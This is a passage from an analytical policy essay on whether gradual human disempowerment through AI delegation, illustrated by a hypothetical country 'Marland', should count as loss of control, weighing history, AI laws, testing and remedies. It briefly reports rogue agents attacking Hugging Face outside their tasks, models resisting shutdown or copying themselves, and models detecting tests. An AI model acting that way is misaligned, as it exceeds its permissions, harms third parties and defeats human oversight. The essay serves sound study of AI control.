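But being needed doesn't always give people power. After the Black Death killed much of Europe's population, scarce labour helped English peasants get higher wages. In much of eastern Europe, lords later responded to scarce labour by tying peasants to the land. Employers and rulers who need people have reason both to bargain with them and to coerce them. People have bargaining power only if they can refuse, so the reply is right only about societies in which they could.

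People might also use their bargaining power before they lose it. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it. It borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door while people decide whether to go through. It also suggests that the expectation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

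Research on drift gives this criticism some support. Galvin and Hacker studied four American policies that drifted, and in each case the people who lost out adapted or formed new groups. Drift in health care and welfare eventually led to major new laws, but drift in labour law and disability insurance did not. They also found that politicians and organised groups usually lead the response to drift, and voters seldom do. The groups need money, expertise and patience. Marlanders would have more money and expertise early on, when the damage is still hard to see.

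### Four historical tests

If bargaining power matters, citizens of rentier states, which live off oil or other resources, should have less influence. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that oil-exporting countries tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for oil to make a country more authoritarian. The evidence for the reply is mixed.

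Oil states differ in how easily they can replace their workers, which the averages leave out. In Iran in 1978, striking oil workers stopped most of the country's exports and helped bring down the shah. The state barely needed its citizens' taxes, but it still needed those workers. In Qatar, roughly nine in ten workers are foreigners, whom the state can replace or send home, so each has little bargaining power even though the state needs workers in general. AI could put many more people in that position, even while some human jobs remain.

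The East India Company is a clear example of a corporation that escaped ordinary control. This British trading company won the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765 and came to rule much of India. Letters between London and India could take half a year to arrive, so the company's directors in London often learned of a war after it had begun. By the early 19th century the company had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. Many of them rebelled in 1857. Britain crushed the rebellion, and Parliament ended the company's rule the following year.

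Both sides can use this history. Indians lost control of their country to a corporation without any AI, but the company depended on people who could turn against it, whereas an army of obedient machines would not have rebelled. Even so, the soldiers' rebellion did not free India, which passed to the British Crown and did not regain its independence until 1947. The company also had owners and officials who grew rich from its rule, so its history is closer to human power concentration than to Marland.

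High-speed trading is closer to Marland's case because firms delegate to software to keep up with one another. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes as trading programs reacted to a large sale and to each other. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. No trader could have slowed the market alone, but an exchange can set rules for everyone who uses it. For example, IEX, an American stock exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds to reduce the advantage of the fastest firms. Marland's finance ministry has no comparable body above it that could set such rules.

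Recommendation algorithms determine what billions of people see, and they can trap users in a similar way. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much money they would need to leave TikTok for four weeks. On average, students wanted $59 if everyone else stayed, but they would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. Many used a product they wished did not exist. But the trap came more from other users than from the algorithm, which the company could change whenever it liked.

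### Three ways to tell the cases apart

One way to distinguish drift from loss of control over AI is to ask whether the loss would have occurred without AI. This test correctly excludes the minimum wage, the East India Company and the British tax cuts, but it includes too much. Butterick retells Winner's account of the mechanical tomato harvester, which only large growers could afford. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and around 32,000 jobs disappeared. Most of that would not have happened without the harvester, yet nobody would say people had lost control over harvesters. The test can also exclude too much. If a rogue AI system shut down a power grid an hour before a storm would have done so, the blackout would have occurred anyway, but the system would still have been out of control.

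Another test is whether people keep leverage, meaning that they can harm the institution in a way it can't easily avoid. Marlanders have lost most of their leverage, while exchanges kept theirs in 2010. The test gives the wrong result for the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents acted outside their assigned tasks but workers and voters had as much leverage over their employers and governments as the day before. Looking only at leverage would miss many cases that are generally considered loss of control.

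Assessors could instead ask whether decisions pass to AI. This test separates the East India Company, where decisions stayed with people, from Marland's ministry, where they passed to the borrowing system. But high-speed trading also meets the test, even though people can still step in. The test also misses a minister who formally decides on every loan but approves them only because the alternatives cost too much.

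The answers for the main cases are as follows.

| Case | Would the loss have occurred without AI? | Do people keep leverage? | Do decisions pass to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | Yes | Yes, through elections and strikes | No |
| Qatar's foreign workers | Yes | Very little | No |
| East India Company | Yes | Some, through its soldiers | No |
| High-speed trading | There was no lasting loss | Yes, through exchanges | Yes |
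| Recommendation algorithms | In part | Some, mostly with the company | Yes, within the company's targets |
| Marland | Probably not | Very little | Yes |

Only Marland combines a loss that depends on AI, very little leverage and decisions that have passed to machines. Requiring all three would separate Marland from the historical cases. It would also include a dictatorship in which AI replaces the police and the civil service but obeys one man, so an assessor who wants to isolate the purely structural case must also require that no group of people can change course. Because the Hugging Face attack doesn't meet the leverage condition, the three conditions together can only sort gradual losses, not define loss of control as a whole.

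The entry for Marland is "probably not" rather than "no" because its competitors would have pressed it to borrow cheaply even without AI. But before AI, every government had to employ people to manage its debt, so competition could not remove them all. A critic who thinks bond markets had already made Marland's elections pointless would answer "yes", and would have good reason to call its condition drift.

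### Exclusion or a threshold

The objection that a broad category would cover most of modern history is a better argument for setting a threshold than for excluding Marland. A threshold could require that a whole society has lost the ability to change course and cannot regain it because AI has replaced the people whose refusal to cooperate used to matter. Marland may meet that threshold, while the tomato growers and the British government do not.

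Whether Marland has lost control depends on where the threshold is set. If a gradual loss of control counts only once it has triggered a catastrophe, Marland does not qualify until something collapses. The hierarchy of goals that Chin and colleagues describe suggests instead that Marland's freight company could lose control of its prices without the country losing control, as long as voters could still change the rules for every company.

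The worry that a broad category would hide what is distinctive about misaligned AI doesn't depend on whether Marland has historical precedents, because its obedient machines would differ from a system that resists shutdown either way. A threshold doesn't address this worry, because once Marland crossed it, Marland would still be in the same category as that system. Subcategories would help, provided that people who quote the total also mention the parts. Someone who doubts that they will, or who thinks control over AI simply means that AI obeys, has a reason to exclude Marland that no comparison with corporations or oil states can refute.

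Anyone who prefers a threshold needs a way to tell when a society is near it. In the strike example, people's share of output could fall from 60% to 21% without a single strike failing. Someone who judged people's bargaining power by how often their strikes succeeded would see no change until that power was nearly gone.

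## What the classification changes for laws, testing and remedies

Laws on AI already contain thresholds for loss of control, based on how a model behaves or how much damage it does. People could therefore lose all their bargaining power without any model crossing a threshold. To see how far such laws reach, suppose Marland had copied three texts word for word: the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53, and a bill before the United States Senate.

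### What the legal texts cover

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines loss of control as the risk of people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Marland's finance ministry can do all three with its borrowing system. The code treats misalignment with human values only as a possible cause of this risk, so the ministry wouldn't have lost control under this definition even if, as a critic could say, the system is misaligned with what Marlanders value.

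Marland might come under another part of the code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers must also look for systemic risks beyond the four that the code lists. The code's examples include risks to economic security and democratic processes. Under the code, providers should also consider whether a harm would take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time" to undo, which describes the minister's position well. However, a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. If a cheap model two years behind the best ones can set freight prices, a provider could reasonably leave that risk out.

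The experts who chaired its drafting describe the code as a voluntary way for providers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for these providers are binding and have applied since August 2025.

SB 53 became law in September 2025. California was still implementing it in November 2026, according to Ziosi and colleagues in *Trust but Verify* (2026). Under the law, according to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53* (2025), developers of the largest models must report critical safety incidents to the state. Loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. Large developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things,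 such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's or user's control. Marland's decline triggers no duty under the law because it took twenty years, injured nobody and consisted of decisions that people had approved.

The law's built-in review is unlikely to change this. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only to the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers.

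Even active loss of control can fall outside SB 53. The law did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI had opposed the law but later asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. A federal bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not it hurts anyone. This definition would make it easier to cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but not Marland, whose people haven't lost control of a model.

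The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines a loss-of-control scenario by what an AI system does, such as disobeying instructions, pursuing unintended goals or subverting shutdown. Marland's systems do none of these. But the bill also lists a separate kind of "adverse AI incident", a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Marland's labour market has eroded, but its companies compete fiercely and its people can still vote and protest. Marland therefore doesn't meet this definition if "and" means that all three must erode.

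The bill would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those who refuse. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who owns or substantially modifies an advanced system for use in commerce, so Marland's freight company might have to take part if it owned its system. The bill is not law. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the sponsors were pressing for a vote, but that the Speaker of the House had signalled no action before the elections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, that draft could displace SB 53.

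| Text | Would Marland count as loss of control? | Could it trigger another duty? | Who would have the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | No, because people can direct and stop each model | Possibly, as a risk to the economy or democracy | Providers of the most advanced models |
| SB 53 | No, because nobody lost control of a model or was hurt | No | Developers of the largest models |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No, because the systems behave as intended | Possibly, as an erosion of markets and liberties | Developers, including some owners |

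### One developer or thousands of deployers

A duty on the developer makes sense when the model itself is dangerous. The developer can test it before release, retrain it or withhold it, and doing so removes the danger wherever people would have used the model. If the model harms someone anyway, investigators know to examine the developer's tests.

Suppose 5,000 organisations in Marland have delegated important decisions, and each adds equally to the pressure on the rest. If a regulator orders one of them to stop, 99.98% of the pressure remains. The developer of the borrowing system can do little more. If it stops selling to Marland, the ministry will buy a similar system from someone else. If it improves the system, the ministry will have even less reason to return decisions to its officials.

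A government can still change what millions of people do by regulating a few manufacturers. For example, it can reduce pollution by requiring carmakers to fit catalytic converters, without inspecting how everyone drives. But no component would make Marland's interest bill affordable.

A developer could still make it easier for people to take decisions back from AI by building systems that record their reasons in a form a new official could use, and by helping customers practice working without AI. It could also tell governments how many customers in each industry let its systems act without approval, which no single customer knows and a regulator would have trouble finding out. The EU code already lists the number of business users and the level of human oversight as possible sources of systemic risk, so a provider that collected such figures would have a place to report them.

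SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes, so a developer that promised in its framework to monitor delegation might have to do so. But the law defines the framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, and a court could decide that a promise about gradual delegation isn't part of it.

### Testing models and measuring influence

Researchers can test for active loss of control by giving a model a chance to undermine control and recording what it does. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the Singapore Consensus, cite experiments on whether models copy themselves, resist shutdown or improve the software around them. They consider the results early evidence about particular abilities and say current systems are still not capable enough to cause loss of control. Such tests are becoming less reliable because some models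 can tell when they are being tested.

The same passage contains no proposed tests for gradual disempowerment, only proposals for research into its dynamics and "informed conversations" about keeping control of institutions. This imbalance is understandable, because model evaluations should be reproducible under the EU code, and a laboratory can restart a model many times, but nobody can rerun Marland's last twenty years with different laws.

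Researchers could instead track people's influence over time. Besides AI's share of the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes without meaningful human oversight. For culture, they suggest measuring how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. For the state, they suggest tracking how far governments rely on AI to make policy and how complex laws have become, as a sign of whether people can still understand them.

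Some of the indicators already exist. Statisticians have long measured labour's share of income, and Anthropic has estimated how much of its own research AI leads. But nobody appears to have built the full set for a whole country. *I started with a workplace question*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about gradual disempowerment, still treats developing indicators of how much influence people retain, and setting thresholds for them, as future work.

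Even the full set wouldn't show whether people could take back decision-making. A government could measure this more directly by comparing the yearly cost of returning to human decision-makers with the money it has to spare. Suppose Marland always has 3 billion to spare.

| Years since the ministry delegated | Does the system stop when told to? | Extra yearly cost of borrowing through officials | Share of spare money |
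|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.3 billion | 10% |
| 10 | Yes | 1.2 billion | 40% |
| 15 | Yes | 2.1 billion | 70% |
| 20 | Yes | 3.3 billion | 110% |

A shutdown test gives the same reassuring result every year, while the last column shows the minister's choice disappearing. That column also gives a warning well before the choice is gone, which a count of successful strikes would not.

The ministry should estimate the cost of going back to officials twice, first assuming that it does so alone and then assuming that competing governments do the same. If going back alone would cost 3.3 billion but going back together would cost 0.4 billion, Marland mainly needs a treaty. If both would cost about 3 billion because the experienced officials have retired, Marland needs to train new ones first.

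These figures would be easy to manipulate. A ministry that likes its system has a reason to exaggerate the cost of replacing it, so someone else should check the estimate, preferably by having officials handle part of the borrowing for a few months.

### Which remedies serve both

A remedy for a dangerous model can be useless in Marland or even make things worse. Solender reports that two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, have proposed requiring AI companies to include a "kill switch" that a human can activate. It could be valuable against a system that resists people, provided the system can't disable it. Marland's minister already has such a switch, but after using it she had to turn the system back on.

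Alignment research could even speed up Marland's decline. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say that worries about reliability and security are a leading obstacle to using AI agents, and they see safety research partly as a way to remove it. Companies that trust their systems more will probably delegate more to them. Success in alignment could therefore make gradual disempowerment a more urgent problem, though this isn't a good reason to leave systems misaligned.

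| Remedy | Effect on a model that resists people | Effect in Marland |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Addresses the cause | Small, and may encourage delegation |
| Ability to shut systems down | Can stop the model | None, since it already exists |
| Competition policy | May reduce dependence on one supplier | Could increase or reduce the pressure to delegate |
| Tax on delegation | May keep the model out of some important roles | Helps if competitors pay it too |
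| Wider ownership | Little | Spreads income but doesn't bring back human managers |
| Limits on delegation | Reduce the damage the model can do | Help if competitors accept them too |
| Trained staff in reserve | Make it affordable to switch the model off | Make it affordable to take decisions back |

Competition policy usually aims to make companies compete harder, which in Marland would give them more reason to delegate to AI. Marland would need to exempt agreements between companies to keep their human managers from competition law, and someone would have to make sure the companies didn't use the exemption to raise prices.

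Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing income from AI and using some of the money to support human participation in important sectors. The tax makes delegation less profitable, and the spending keeps people employed in roles where they have influence. But the state would also come to depend on revenue from the tax, so a finance minister may hesitate to discourage delegation further.

Giving every citizen shares would protect people from poverty and make it harder for a small elite to take all the gains. But it wouldn't address Marland's main problem, because the new owners couldn't afford human managers either.

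Limits on delegation work against both dangers, but the right limit depends on the danger. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each AI system only the permissions it needs for its task, and checking whether it needs each tool or resource at all. This would restrain a misaligned system but do much less for Marland, because the borrowing system can't do its job without permission to commit the state's money. A limit that helped Marland would have to restrict which jobs people give to AI, such as through a law reserving the annual borrowing plan for officials.

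Trained staff in reserve may be the best remedy for both. Suppose Marland spends 10 million a year to keep 50 officials who regularly handle part of the borrowing, and their experience cuts the cost of going back from 3.3 billion to 2.4 billion. The minister could then afford to cancel the system, or to switch it off if it began to pursue aims of its own. An off switch is of little use to a country that can't manage without the system. Private companies are less likely to pay for reserve staff voluntarily, since a freight company with spare managers has costs that its competitors avoid. A government could require all of them to keep such staff, as many countries require banks to hold capital against losses.

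### Four ways to classify Marland

An assessor or lawmaker could count structural cases as loss of control, exclude them, give them their own category, or count them only above a threshold.

The best argument for counting gradual disempowerment as loss of control is that loss of control already has tests, deadlines and people responsible for it. Risks outside such a category are examined only if someone chooses to look for them. This concern is realistic, because under SB 53 nobody would have to assess Marland's condition, and under the EU code a provider has to decide for itself whether the risk belongs on its list.

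But including structural cases could weaken duties that lawmakers wrote for dangerous models. CSET notes that under the EU code, providers must keep reducing each risk until it is acceptable. A provider can retrain a model that resists shutdown, but it can't by itself remove the competition between Marland and other governments. Regulators would have to either keep an obedient model off the market, which would only send customers to competing models, or accept a higher level of loss-of-control risk. The looser standard might then also apply to a model that resists shutdown.

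A broad label can also make broken promises harder to detect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If loss of control means that a model escapes direction, outsiders can look for tests of that, but if it also includes people's declining influence, a company could publish a job-market study as its loss-of-control assessment and say it had kept its promise. Stix and colleagues also worry that calling lesser events loss of control will seem like "crying wolf" and make people sceptical of real cases.

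Those are good reasons to exclude structural cases from a law that punishes developers, who need to know in advance what they must prevent. The main argument against exclusion is that nothing may ever prompt lawmakers to correct it. The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53, and within weeks even OpenAI wanted a stronger law. Solender says Congress now tends to cooperate across party lines mainly in crises. Marland made a series of sensible decisions and never had a crisis, so a gap in its laws could stay open until few people had the power to close it.

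A separate category would keep the two kinds of evidence apart and let a different body take charge, such as a finance ministry or a national statistics office. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill partly does this by listing damage to markets and liberties separately. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Blumenthal says a federal body would scrutinise models for threats to "infrastructure, labor markets, and civil liberties". However, the bill gives the job to a Department of Energy programme that tests individual models. Testers could examine the borrowing system for months and find that it borrows cheaply and stops when told to. A separate category helps only if someone has the duty, the money and the right data to assess the risk, because otherwise the risk could be listed there without anyone intending to deal with it.

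A threshold would leave out ordinary institutional drift while keeping the gravest structural cases under the label that officials take most seriously. Marland, for example, could cross it when going back to human decision-makers cost more than the country could spare. But a duty that began at that point would come too late. The ministry would reach a warning level of 50% between the tenth and fifteenth years, when the minister could still afford to act. Any such number would be somewhat arbitrary, and so far no government collects the figures needed to tell whether it has reached one.

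Governments can also use different options for different purposes. A law that fines developers could define loss of control narrowly, while a national risk assessment reports structural disempowerment separately and names the office responsible for it. That office could then require ministries to rehearse taking decisions back from AI once costs passed the warning level. Each duty would then fall to someone able to carry it out, but Marland would still depend on other governments, which its laws cannot bind.
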